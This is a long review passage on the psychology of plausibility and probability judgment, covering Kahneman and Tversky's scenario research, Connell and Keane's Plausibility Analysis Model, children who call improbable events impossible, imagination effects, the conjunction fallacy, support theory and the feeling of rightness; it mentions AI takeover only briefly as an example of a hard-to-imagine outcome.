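Their main experiment looked at how people imagine a different past. Students read about a Mr Jones, who died when a drugged driver's truck hit his car at a junction. In one version he had left work at the usual time but taken an unusual route home, and in the other he had left early and taken his usual route. The students then completed a sentence beginning "If only". When the route was unusual, 33 students changed the route and 2 changed the departure time. When the time was unusual, 8 changed the route and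 16 changed the time.

No student wrote that Mr Jones would have lived if he had reached the junction a few seconds earlier, even though it was an extraordinary coincidence that the two vehicles met at that moment. So how easily people can imagine an event turning out differently doesn't depend only on how improbable its parts were.

This is indirect evidence about how people judge future events, and Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged a lack of research on the errors in such judgments. They hypothesised that people underestimate the chance of outcomes that come about slowly, because people prefer scenarios with dramatic turning points. They also hypothesised that people favour outcomes that have one plausible scenario over outcomes that could come about in many unlikely ways.

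The second error could be large. Suppose one outcome can happen in only one way, which has a 30% chance. Another can happen in 20 independent ways, each with a 3% chance. The second outcome is more probable, at 1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%, but none of the ways it could happen is convincing by itself. If AI takeover could happen in many ways, each of them unlikely, people could underrate its probability for this reason.

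### The Plausibility Analysis Model

Connell and Keane (2006), in *A Model of Plausibility*, turned a similar idea into a computer program, the Plausibility Analysis Model (PAM). It takes two sentences that describe an event and gives them a plausibility score from 0 to 10. According to the theory behind it, a scenario is plausible if prior knowledge supports it in several ways, if the explanation is simple, and if it requires little conjecture. The program works in five steps:

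1. It puts each sentence into a standard form. "The pack saw the fox. The hounds growled" becomes see(pack, fox) and growl(dog).
2. It looks up each verb in a knowledge base, which lists the conditions that must hold for the verb to apply. Only an animal can see, for example, and the knowledge base records that a pack contains dogs and that dogs are animals.
3. It finds every way of meeting the conditions of the second sentence and stores each one as a path. The dogs may be growling at the fox because they are hunting it, which requires dogs to be predators and foxes to be prey. They may also be growling because they are in pain.
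4. It marks a path as hypothetical if the path needs something that the sentences don't mention, such as another animal for the dogs to growl at.
5. It calculates the score from the number of paths, their average length and how many are hypothetical.

Connell and Keane (2005), in *Broadening Plausibility*, give this formula for the score:

score = 10 × [1 − (1 − 1/(L + 1)) / (P + 1 − H)]²

P is the number of paths, L is the average number of conditions in a path, and H is the proportion of paths that are hypothetical. The score rises as P increases and falls as L or H increases.

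One of the test scenarios was "The waitress dropped the cup. The cup glistened." The program found two paths, with an average of three conditions each, and both were hypothetical. P is therefore 2, L is 3 and H is 1:

score = 10 × [1 − (1 − 1/4) / (2 + 1 − 1)]² = 10 × [1 − 0.375]² = 3.9

People gave this scenario an average of 4.2. The table compares it with three other endings.

| Second sentence | Paths | Average length | Paths that are not hypothetical | Model's score | People's rating |
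|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cup smashed. | 11 | 3.6 | 2 | 8.7 | 9.8 |
| The cup was delicate. | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| The cup glistened. | 2 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| The cup floated. | 0 | – | 0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The program gives a score of 0 when it finds no path. The 2006 version uses the number of non-hypothetical paths instead of the proportion of hypothetical ones, and some of its published scores differ by 0.1 or 0.2 from those this formula gives.

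### How well the scores match people's ratings

Connell and Keane compared the program's scores with people's average ratings of 60 sentence pairs. The correlation was 0.776, so the scores accounted for about 60% of the variation in the ratings. They had written the knowledge base without consulting the sentence pairs and did not adjust it afterwards to improve the fit.

The pairs were of four kinds, like the four endings in the table. People rated pairs with a causal link at 7.8 on average. Pairs whose second sentence described something averaged 5.5, those in which one event simply followed another averaged 4.2, and unrelated pairs averaged 2.0. The model's averages were in the same order, at 8.3, 6.1, 5.5 and 1.5. Much of the overall correlation may come from these large gaps between kinds, in which case the model could be worse at predicting which of two causally linked pairs people find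 more plausible.

The fit is better evidence for the general idea than for the exact formula. The order of the four kinds stayed the same when Connell and Keane changed the weight of each variable by up to about half. But the relative importance of the variables differs between versions of the formula. In the 2005 version, the number and length of paths matter equally and conjecture matters little, while in the 2006 version, the number of paths without conjecture matters most.

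The formula can also, oddly, score many hypothetical paths above a single short path that needs no conjecture. A single path can score at most 5.6, while ten hypothetical paths with five conditions each would score 8.4. Kahneman and Tversky expected the opposite, that people would underrate an event with many unlikely routes.

Connell and Keane intended the paths to represent the explanations that different members of a group would think of, which reduces this conflict. A high number of paths may then mean that nearly everyone finds some explanation, rather than that each person finds many. On that reading, the model predicts a group's average rating but doesn't describe one person's search for an explanation. Someone who can think of only one weak explanation may still find the event implausible.

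### Explaining a claim and recognising it

A claim can be new to someone but easy to explain, or familiar but hard to explain. Few people have heard that a lorry full of glue overturned on a particular road this morning and held up traffic for hours, but anyone can see how the accident would cause the delay. Most people who live by the sea know that it usually has two high tides a day, but many can't explain why there is a second one when the moon is on the other side of the Earth.

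In Connell and Keane's (2004) experiments, which supplied the ratings for the model, plausibility depended much more on the kind of link between the events than on the wording of the sentences. When they kept the event the same but varied whether the two sentences used words that tend to occur in similar contexts, plausibility did not reliably change. The kind of link affected plausibility even though the researchers had not shown participants some scenarios more often than others. Referential theory also explains judged truth by links in memory, but those links need not be causal.

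Plausible explanations can take time to find. Connell and Keane (2003), in *PAM*, report that people took longer to judge the plausibility of causal sentence pairs than of pairs whose second sentence described something, but rated the causal pairs as more plausible. Working out that a fall broke a cup takes longer than accepting that a cup is delicate, but it gives a better reason to believe the story. Plausibility therefore seems to depend on how good an explanation is as well as how quickly people find it.

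In two experiments reported in *Making the Implausible Plausible*, Connell (2004) found that encouraging people to connect the events of an implausible scenario made it seem more plausible. Because the events stayed the same, this suggests that making the connection caused the change, although the encouragement could also have suggested to participants that a connection existed.

### Children who call improbable events impossible

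In *Improbable or impossible?*, Shtulman and Carey (2007) asked 48 children aged 4 to 8 and 16 adults whether various events could happen in real life. The children agreed with the adults that nobody can walk through a brick wall. But they often said that nobody could have a pet zebra or drink onion juice, which the adults considered strange but possible. One proposed explanation is that children try to think of circumstances in which the event would occur, and call it impossible when they can't think of any.

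*Denying the possible* (Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues, 2026) reviews many replications of the finding, including some from China and Iran. Low probability alone doesn't seem to be the cause, because children accept that someone could draw the only red marble from a bag that also holds ten blue ones. They can see the marble in the bag, so they don't have to imagine how the event would come about.

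Some later results fit the explanation. Children judged a larger number of improbable events possible if their parents, while reading to them, had speculated about how such things could happen, for example that a lion could become a pet if someone tamed it as a cub. But the parents chose how to talk, so other differences between families could account for this.

Other results are harder to reconcile with this account. In one study, 6- and 7-year-olds could explain how strange events might come about, such as buying a peacock from a pet shop, but still overwhelmingly denied that the events could happen. Many young children also say that a child can't lie to a parent, although they have probably done so themselves and can presumably think of a way for it to happen.

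Another experiment separated knowledge of a mechanism from knowledge of similar cases. Researchers told children how a juicer works and asked whether someone could drink cauliflower juice. The explanation made no difference when its example was apple juice, but children said yes more often when the example was pickle juice. In other experiments, children were also more likely to accept that someone could have a pet zebra after hearing about a person with a pet elephant. A similar case therefore helped even without a mechanism, while the mechanism alone did not. Children accepted improbable events most often when they had both.

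These results are a poor guide to how adults make quick judgments. Goulding and colleagues report that time pressure makes adults more likely to call immoral acts impossible, but not improbable events. Even young children may distinguish impossible events from improbable ones better than their answers suggest. In *Young children distinguish the impossible from the merely improbable*, Stahl and Feigenson (2024) showed nearly identical events to 335 children aged 2 and 3. The children learned more after an impossible event than after one that was only unlikely.

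### Surprise as difficulty of explanation

In *Why some surprises are more surprising than others*, Foster and Keane (2015) argue that surprise reflects a person's estimate of the mental work needed to explain an event. Many psychologists have instead treated it as a response to something improbable or unexpected. In eight experiments, Foster and Keane found that adults were more surprised by outcomes that were harder to explain.

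Suppose someone gets home one day to find their wallet missing, and another day to find their belt missing. They may never have lost either before, but a thief or a hole in a pocket would explain the wallet. The missing belt should be more surprising because they can't think how it could have disappeared.

Someone who sees that their belt is gone has to accept it and look for an explanation, but someone who only hears a strange claim can reject it. If both reactions start from the same difficulty, a gut rejection could be surprise at a claim the listener feels free to deny. This is an extrapolation, because Foster and Keane studied surprise, not disbelief. But Munnich and Ranney (2019), in *Learning From Surprise*, do warn of a tendency to equate difficulty with implausibility. They cite evidence that people can overcome this tendency, and they see surprise as a useful signal that a person's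 beliefs may need to change.

### Explanations people only think they have

People may feel they can explain something when they can't. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). They asked students to rate how well they understood devices such as zippers, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The students then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, because writing the explanations exposed gaps they had not noticed.

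The drop could have reflected a general loss of confidence after a hard task. Rozenblit and Keil therefore gave similar tests on other kinds of knowledge, including facts such as the names of capital cities, the plots of films, and procedures such as baking biscuits. The illusion was much weaker for these. It was strongest for devices with visible parts, perhaps because people mistake seeing the parts for knowing how they work.

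The illusion of explanatory depth complicates the account of plausibility. If a person judges an event plausible because an explanation seems available, they may never find out whether they could give one. They could accept a claim based on an outline that is missing its most important step. This error is most likely with familiar machines and institutions, so a forecast that everything will keep working normally may seem better explained than it is. However, Rozenblit and Keil measured people's ratings of their own understanding and did not test whether the illusion makes claims seem more plausible.

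### Plausibility in science lessons

Climate change is useful for studying plausibility because students can compare two causal explanations of the same warming. One is that the sun is giving out more energy, which is easy to picture because people know that a stronger fire warms a room more. The other is that gases from human activity trap heat. To follow this explanation, students need to understand that the atmosphere lets sunlight in more easily than it lets heat out. The simpler explanation is wrong about recent decades, because satellites have measured no rise in the sun's output that could account for the warming.

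In *Plausibility Judgments in Conceptual Change and Epistemic Cognition* (2016), Lombardi, Nussbaum and Sinatra present a theory that treats plausibility as a tentative judgment about how likely an explanation is to be true compared with its alternatives. People often make this judgment automatically but can reconsider it deliberately. The theory draws on Connell and Keane's work and adds other influences, including how credible a person finds the source.

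In a 2013 study, the same researchers had tested one way of prompting middle school pupils to reconsider. Pupils in one group drew arrows from several pieces of evidence to each of the two explanations, to show whether the evidence supported it, contradicted it or had nothing to do with it. Afterwards, they found the human explanation more plausible relative to the solar one and knew more about climate change. A comparison group that did a different climate activity showed no significant change in either.

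Pupils had to evaluate evidence as well as understand a mechanism, so the exercise doesn't isolate the effect of a better explanation. They may also have worked out which answer their teacher considered correct. But the results suggest that comparing explanations can change pupils' first judgments of plausibility in a way that repeating a statement would not.

### Radio across the ocean and the overbalanced wheel

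Goulding and colleagues mention that people confidently and wrongly argued that radio signals could not cross oceans. There was good reason to doubt it, because radio waves travel in roughly straight lines and the curve of the Earth ought to block them. When Guglielmo Marconi reported receiving a signal from across the Atlantic in 1901, nobody had established how it could have got there. The following year, Arthur Kennelly and Oliver Heaviside each suggested that an electrically conducting layer high in the atmosphere was bending the waves back towards the ground. Experiments in the 1920s confirmed that the layer existed.

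The formula from the Plausibility Analysis Model gives a rough score for such a claim. Suppose a physicist in 1901 could think of one path with three conditions, one of which was the unknown layer. With P = 1, L = 3 and H = 1, the score is 0.6. Once the layer is discovered, the path is no longer hypothetical, so H falls to 0 and the score rises to 3.9. The claim was just as true before the discovery, so the low score reflected what physicists didn't yet know about the atmosphere.

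The claim that an overbalanced wheel will turn forever is false, but it has a vivid mechanism. In this classic design for a perpetual motion machine, hinged weights hang around the rim, swinging outwards on the side going down and folding inwards on the side coming up. A weight further from the centre has more leverage, as anyone who has sat on a seesaw knows, so it seems that the descending side should always pull harder and keep the wheel turning.

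The wheel slows down and stops. The weights on the descending side have more leverage, but at any moment there are more weights on the other side. Over a full turn these effects cancel out, so nothing keeps the wheel turning against friction. Someone who pictures only the outstretched weights has built a short, familiar explanation without noticing what is missing from it, much like the students who thought they understood zippers.

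The conservation of energy rules out any machine of this kind, so an engineer's instant rejection of the wheel rests on a principle. This differs from rejecting a claim because no explanation comes to mind. The sceptic about radio fell between these cases, since the curve of the Earth was a real obstacle but didn't rule out every route. Goulding and colleagues describe a similar difference in how children justify their answers. Younger children often just repeat that an event is impossible, while older children increasingly name a fact or principle that would prevent it. The Plausibility Analysis Model doesn't represent this difference well, because it gives a low score whenever it finds few ways an event could happen, whether a law of nature forbids the event or the knowledge base is incomplete.

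## How imagining a scenario changes its judged probability

If people find an event plausible when they can see how it might happen, imagining it should make it seem more likely. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s by asking people to imagine or explain an outcome and then rate its chances. These ratings are closer to probability judgments than the truth ratings used in research on repetition.

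### Elections, football seasons and case histories

Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, describe an early example from 1977. Ross, Lepper and colleagues gave participants the case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain why a patient might later have done something specific, such as committing suicide. Participants knew the event was hypothetical, but explaining it still made them think the patient was more likely to do it.

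In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) tested whether imagining an outcome, without explaining it, makes it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, he asked 97 undergraduates to imagine Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated his chances higher than those who imagined a Ford victory did.

In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. According to Kitzmann and Mistele in *The Availability Heuristic*, they were University of Pittsburgh students and the team was their own. Students who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major post-season match. But the two groups did not differ in the season record they predicted, as they should have if imagining a good season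 had made students more optimistic about the team in general.

In both experiments, Carroll also asked some students to explain the outcome they had imagined, but this made no further difference. He mainly compared people who had imagined opposite outcomes, so these comparisons don't show how far either group had moved from its original view.

Other researchers have found similar effects for events in people's own lives, such as winning a contest or being arrested. In a 1982 study, homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. That result is weaker evidence about judged probability, since imagining the benefits may simply have made them want the service more.

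Imagining a scenario can also improve people's judgments of probability. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* lists two 2021 articles by Sinclair and colleagues. One reports that imagining a personalised scenario raised the perceived risk of viral transmission selectively in older adults. The other reports that people judged pandemic risks better when researchers paired facts with imagined consequences.

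### Explaining one outcome or two

Hirt and Markman measured the effect against a control group. They gave 307 students information about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, including four answers each had supposedly given on a test of risk-taking. Two of each firefighter's answers were risky and two were cautious, so the answers showed no link between risk-taking and success.

Some students then explained why risk-taking might be linked to success, to failure, or to neither. Others explained two of these possibilities in turn, and the control group did maths problems. Finally, all the students rated their own view of the link from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive) and estimated the correlation.

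| Task | Average rating | Estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems only | 8.24 | 0.32 |
| Explained a negative link | 5.87 | −0.17 |
| Explained no link | 8.10 | 0.29 |
| Explained a positive link | 10.12 | 0.65 |
| Explained two possibilities (six groups) | 8.24 to 8.93 | 0.26 to 0.33 |

Explaining a link in either direction moved students' average rating by about two points. Explaining a second possibility brought it back to about the control group's level, even when that possibility was no link rather than the opposite link.

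The students' written reasons suggest how this happened. Those who had explained one possibility mentioned 1.29 possible relationships on average, compared with 1.55 in the control group and 1.58 among those who had explained two. Explaining one possibility seems to have stopped some students from thinking of others. In a later experiment, Hirt and Markman found that the correction depended on how plausible the alternative seemed. Asking someone to explain a far-fetched alternative may therefore do little to correct their judgment.

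### Ease of imagining or temporary belief

Carroll attributed his results to the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely an event is by how easily examples or images of it come to mind. Imagining a Carter victory makes it easier to picture again a few minutes later, and people mistake that ease for a sign that it is likely.

Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed this research and proposed a different explanation. To imagine or explain an outcome, people temporarily assume it is true and consider how well it could account for the relevant evidence. This changes which evidence they look for and how they interpret it, and they neglect the alternatives. On this account, any task that requires people to treat a claim as true will make them more confident in it. This would explain why asking Carroll's students to explain the outcome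 as well as imagine it did not increase the effect.

According to Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006), merely specifying a future event makes it seem more likely, although the effect is particularly strong when people imagine or explain it first.

Most of the outcomes in these experiments are easy to imagine, so the effects of ease and temporary belief are hard to tell apart. Outcomes that are hard to imagine can help distinguish their effects. If temporary belief is sufficient, trying to imagine such an outcome should still make it seem more likely, but if ease matters, trying could make it seem less likely.

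### When the scenario is hard to imagine

Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, tested this with an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on the participants' campus. For some students, the symptoms were easy to imagine, such as muscle aches, low energy and severe headaches. For others, they were hard to imagine, such as a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver.

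In each of these groups, some students only read the description, while others also imagined having the disease for three weeks and wrote about how they would feel. All of them then rated how likely they were to catch it.

Among students who only read about the disease, the type of symptoms made no reliable difference to how likely they thought they were to catch it. Compared with only reading about the disease, imagining the easy symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch it, and imagining the hard symptoms made them think they were less likely to.

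This reversal is hard to explain if temporary belief always increases confidence, because students in both groups imagined being ill. Koehler's account could allow for it if people also notice when a hypothesis fits badly with what they know.

However, the two sets of symptoms differed in more than how easy they were to imagine. Nearly every student has had a headache and felt tired, so imagining the easy symptoms may have reminded them of times when they felt that way. Few would have had a similar memory of an inflamed liver. Imagining the symptoms may therefore have changed their judgments by bringing different evidence to mind, and the feeling of difficulty may have played no part.

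Other experiments test the effect of feeling difficulty more directly. Kitzmann and Mistele describe a 1991 study in which Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall 6 or 12 occasions when they had been assertive. Although they had more examples, those who recalled 12 rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because finding so many was hard.

Sanna and Schwarz (2003), in *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, asked participants to list either 4 or 12 other ways that the 2000 US presidential election, or a college football game, could have ended. Those who had to list 12 found it hard and took this as a sign that few other endings had been possible, so the actual result seemed more predictable all along. When participants attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge, the trend reversed.

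Sanna and Schwarz studied events that had already happened, but their result supports Sherman and colleagues' interpretation. Failing to imagine an outcome can lower its judged probability, at least when people take the failure as information about the world rather than about themselves.

By analogy, someone who tries to picture an AI takeover and can't may end up more sceptical than if they had never tried. This goes beyond the evidence, because Sherman and colleagues' students had to imagine what the illness would feel like, not how they would catch it. A person can have no idea how an inflamed liver feels and still understand how an infection spreads. Difficulty in picturing the experience of an event is poor evidence against it, but difficulty in finding any cause for it can be better evidence if the person knows enough about the subject that they would probably have found one.

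### Details that make a story more convincing

A forecast that includes a cause, like the earlier one about a storm closing a bridge, can seem more plausible than a forecast of the outcome alone, but it can't be more probable. Judging a combination of events more probable than one of those events alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, first demonstrated the problem in an experiment on words. They gave students a minute to list seven-letter words of a given form. Students listed an average of 6.4 words ending in "ing" but only 2.9 with "n" as the sixth letter, even though every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. Other students estimated how many such words appear in four pages of a novel, and their median estimates were 13.4 for "ing" words and 4.7 for words with "n" in sixth place.

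They found the same pattern in forecasts. In each comparison below, one group judged the probability of an outcome, and another judged the probability of the same outcome together with a possible cause. The percentages are geometric means, which give less weight to a few very high answers than ordinary averages do.

| Participants | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 245 students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people: 3.1% |
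| 115 people at a forecasting congress | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the US and the Soviet Union suspend relations: 0.47% |
| The same congress | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

Most people at the congress were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Tversky and Kahneman suggest the effect was smaller for oil because a large drop in consumption already brings a price rise to mind. In similar problems, they found that adding a motive makes an action seem more likely when the motive is reasonable, fairly likely and not obvious. For example, half of the students ranked a businessman under investigation as more likely to have killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than to be a drug addict. Only 23%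 did so when the statement gave no motive.

A causal link between the details also matters. When 115 students compared "Mr. F. has had one or more heart attacks" with a version adding that he was over 55, 58% judged the longer version more probable. The proportion fell to 29% when the person over 55 was someone else, Mr. G., whose age could not help explain Mr. F.'s heart attack.

Critics have argued that participants may understand "probable" in its everyday sense, close to "plausible", and so have made no mathematical error. Tversky and Kahneman found the same error in a choice between bets that did not use the word. The bets were on sequences of green (G) and red (R) from a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of 59 people, 63% would rather have bet on RGRRRG than on RGRRR, even though anyone who rolls the longer sequence has also rolled the shorter one.

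In the forecasting experiments, each person judged only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The two groups' answers are inconsistent, but we can't tell from that which is wrong. The detailed question may have led people to overestimate the chance of a breakdown in relations, or those who answered the short question may have overlooked an invasion of Poland and given too low an estimate. A scenario can help correct an underestimate of this kind even if it also encourages overestimation.

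### Splitting an event into cases

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, developed an account of probability judgment that covers such oversights. They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. A description has a degree of support, s, which is the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of description A as opposed to B is

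P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose that "the train will be late" has a support of 2 and "the train will be on time" has a support of 8. The judged probability of a late train is 2/10, or 20%. If the first description becomes "the train will be late because of a signal fault, bad weather, a missing driver or something else", and these cases have supports of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the total is 3 and the judged probability rises to 3/11, or 27%. Listing the cases that make up an event is called unpacking. According to the theory, unpacking an event generally raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it.

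Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this with doctors. In one experiment, 59 doctors at Stanford read about a woman with abdominal pain. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and on average they gave "none of the above" 50%. The others saw a list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list.

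In another experiment, 52 expert doctors in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes, knowing that colleagues were estimating the others. The average answers were:

- 14% for dying in hospital
- 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year
- 55% for living between one and ten years
- 69% for living longer than that

Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, but the doctors' estimates add up to 164%. Each estimate was also higher than the frequency in published research, so in this case naming a specific outcome made the doctors less accurate.

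The theory doesn't predict that people will overestimate every possibility they are asked about. Redelmeier and colleagues asked two groups of medical students about the same patient. One group gave him a 78% chance of surviving the hospital stay, and the other gave him a 21% chance of dying during it. These estimates add up to 99%, very close to the correct total of 100%. Totals exceeded 100% only when there were more than two possibilities and most of them were not named.

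Support theory has exceptions. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues point to cases in which the estimates for two opposite statements add up to less than 100%, and in their own experiments they found totals both above and below 100%. Naming a possibility therefore does not always lead people to overestimate it.

Political experts made an error similar to the doctors' when Philip Tetlock had them work through scenarios, as he reported in a 2005 book on expert political judgment. According to Caplan's summary in *Mind Wide Open*, the experts imagined various futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average total for the possible Canadian futures was 158%.

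Dividing each estimate by the total would bring the sum back to 100%, and an outcome at 40% back to 25%, but it wouldn't remove the error if the exercise had inflated some outcomes more than others. According to Caplan, the exercise made experts less accurate because it led them to raise their probabilities for events that did not happen. It most affected open-minded experts who specialised in the subject. Those who relied on one big theory were less affected because they tended to scoff at odd possibilities.

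This is a reason to be cautious about scenario exercises, but the evidence covers only two topics. Canada did not break up, so any exercise that made a break-up seem more likely was bound to reduce accuracy on that question. The same exercise might have improved the experts' forecasts in a period of unexpected upheaval.

Hirt and Markman's students became less biased when they considered alternatives, but Tetlock's experts became less accurate. One possible reason is that the students gave a single answer on a scale, so moving towards one possibility meant moving away from another, whereas the experts could raise every probability at once.

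### A chain of steps and a set of routes

Two calculations show how these errors can distort the comparison between a detailed scenario and a vague one. In the first, an outcome needs five steps, each with an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened. In the second, the outcome can happen by any of ten independent routes, each with a 3% chance.

| | Five steps, all needed | Ten routes, any one enough |
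|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 0.8⁵ | 1 − 0.97¹⁰ |
| Probability of the outcome | 33% | 26% |
| Probability of one step or route | 80% | 3% |

The two outcomes are almost equally likely. But a listener would expect every step in the chain, and each step makes the next easier to picture. If listeners judge the story by its least plausible step, as Kahneman and Tversky suspected people do, they will put its probability at about 80%, more than twice the correct figure. Someone who looks for the most likely single route to the second outcome will find none above 3%, about a ninth of that outcome's correct probability.

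Objections also affect the two differently. If a critic shows that one of the five steps has a 10% chance, the probability of the whole chain falls from 33% to 4%. If a critic rules out one of the ten routes, the total falls only from 26% to 24%.

Both calculations depend on assumptions that are easy to get wrong. For example, the routes may not be independent. Suppose all ten require the same condition, which has a 10% chance, and each then has a 30% chance of succeeding. Each route still has a 3% chance overall, but the probability that at least one succeeds is about 10%, rather than the 26% it would be if the routes were independent.

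Small errors in the probability given to each step can change the result for the whole chain considerably, because the same error can occur at every step. Five steps at 90% each give a total of 59%, while five at 70% give 17%. The result also depends on how many steps someone divides the story into. Someone who uses ten steps instead of five, but still gives each 80%, will arrive at 11%. The story is no less likely than before, so each smaller step should have received a higher probability.

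The 33% is also the probability of reaching the outcome by that chain alone. A sceptic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps and treats the product as the probability of the outcome assumes there is no other way to reach it. This calculation can make almost any event look very improbable, including one that has already happened.

### What a detailed scenario can add to a listener's credence

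Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on its probability, but they warn against using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities.

Suppose a listener gives some outcome a 1% chance because they can't see how it could happen. They then hear a five-step scenario that leads to it and, after thinking about the steps, give each step a 50% chance if the earlier ones have happened. By their own estimates, the whole scenario has about a 3% chance, and the outcome must be at least as probable as any one way of reaching it. To be consistent, the listener must either raise their estimate for the outcome to at least 3% or lower their estimates for some of the steps.

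A listener who had already allowed for that route has no reason to change their credence. Names, dates and dialogue don't raise the bound either, because every detail that could be wrong makes the story less probable. Details can help if they explain why one step would follow from the one before. An account of how a company could fail to notice a fraud might reasonably raise a listener's estimate for that step, but the accountant's name should not.

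A skilled writer can produce a convincing story for many outcomes that will never happen, so the existence of such a story is weak evidence that its outcome will occur. Hirt and Markman's results suggest that it partly helps to work out an equally detailed story for a plausible alternative before settling on a probability. If several outcomes are possible, the listener can also check that their probabilities add up to 100%.

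Some psychologists doubt that people can always reason with probabilities in this way. According to *Conviction Narrative Theory*, people rely on narratives under radical uncertainty, when they can't list the possible outcomes or assign probabilities to them. They adopt a narrative that feels right as an explanation of what they know, then use it to imagine what might happen next. This may well describe how people decide whether to start a business or prepare for an unprecedented danger. But a narrative can feel right because it is coherent and easy to follow. The forecasters at the 1982 congress gave the more coherent story a higher probability, even though it had to be less likely.

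## The feeling of rightness and what it tracks

When a story strikes people as convincing or absurd, they also have some sense of whether that judgment is correct. Psychologists measure this sense separately because people often rely on it when deciding whether to think further.

### Rightness, confidence and the sense of an error

The feeling of rightness that comes with a first answer varies in strength. The psychologist Valerie Thompson said in a conference talk, *Instinct vs Reason*, that an intuition has two parts, the content of the answer and a judgment of how right it feels. Two people can therefore reject the same claim immediately, one with complete certainty and the other with some unease.

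*Meta-Reasoning* (Ackerman and Thompson, 2017) distinguishes the feeling of rightness from several related experiences. The table applies its terms to a diner adding up a restaurant bill.

| Experience | What it concerns | The diner |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | How easily the answer came | A total comes to mind at once |
| Feeling of rightness | Whether the first answer is correct | "That looks right" |
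| Feeling of error | Whether something has gone wrong | A nagging sense of having missed an item |
| Final confidence | How probable it is that the chosen answer is correct | 95% sure, after going through the bill again |

Ease often produces a feeling of rightness, but one can occur without the other. For example, a quiz contestant may think of a name instantly but suspect that the question is a trap. People's final confidence, after any further thought, is usually higher than their confidence in their first answer.

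### The two-response method

In 2011, Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook used a method that shows what people do after a first answer that feels right or wrong. It has three steps:

1. Participants read a problem and give the first answer that comes to mind.
2. They rate how right that answer feels.
3. They take as long as they like to reconsider, then give a final answer.

Researchers record how long participants spend on the third step and whether they change their answer. To make sure the first answer is intuitive, they usually ask participants to confirm that it was the first one they thought of. They often also set a deadline or give participants a second task at the same time. Ackerman and Thompson report good evidence that giving a quick answer first does not alter the final one.

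Participants with a weak feeling of rightness about their first answer spent longer rethinking it and changed it more often than those who felt sure. Researchers have since found the same pattern with many kinds of reasoning problem.

The feeling of rightness was a much poorer guide to whether the answer was correct. Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in a book chapter also called *Meta-Reasoning*, describe the correlation between confidence and accuracy as modest on simple tasks and say it can be zero on difficult ones.

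One example in the chapter has two premises, that some of the artists are beekeepers and that all of the chemists are artists. Many people conclude that some beekeepers are chemists. This doesn't follow, because the group could consist of two artists who keep bees and two other artists who are chemists. But the conclusion repeats the word "some" from the less informative premise, and people tend to use this match as a shortcut. When a conclusion fitted the shortcut, participants in the 2011 study judged it faster, felt surer of their judgment and reconsidered it less, whether or not the conclusion was logically valid.

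These results don't prove that the feeling itself stops people from thinking. Finding a problem easy may be what makes someone answer quickly, feel sure and have nothing left to reconsider. Memory experiments have shown that people's sense of how well they have learned something affects how long they keep studying it. Similar evidence for reasoning would require researchers to change the feeling without changing the problem.

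Extra time also helps less than one might expect. People often keep their first answer, so a correct final answer was usually correct from the start. Ackerman and Thompson call this one of the most surprising findings from the method.

### How people monitor their own reasoning

Ackerman and Thompson place the feeling of rightness in a wider account of how people monitor their thinking. They distinguish solving a problem from monitoring that work, and they compare the monitoring to a thermostat. A thermostat turns the heating on or off depending on the temperature, and people start, continue or stop an effort depending on how certain they feel.

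According to this account, people first judge whether they can solve the problem. If an answer comes to mind immediately, they have a feeling of rightness about it. If they keep working, their confidence in each possible answer changes until they settle on one or give up. Their standards also tend to fall with time. Early on they answer only if they're confident, but later they may offer an answer with as little as 20% confidence, even when they could say "I don't know".

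People can't compare their answer with the correct one while they are still reasoning, so they have to infer how well they are doing from cues. Several cues can mislead them:

- **Speed.** In a 2010 experiment, Topolinski and Reber showed people a problem and then a possible solution. People judged the solution correct more often if it appeared after 50 milliseconds than after 150 or 300, whether or not it was correct.
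- **Pronunciation.** People think a pronounceable anagram such as HIWEN will be easier to solve than HNWEI, but it is harder.
- **Familiar content.** People feel more confident when a logic problem is about familiar things, although what they know about those things can lead them to the wrong conclusion.

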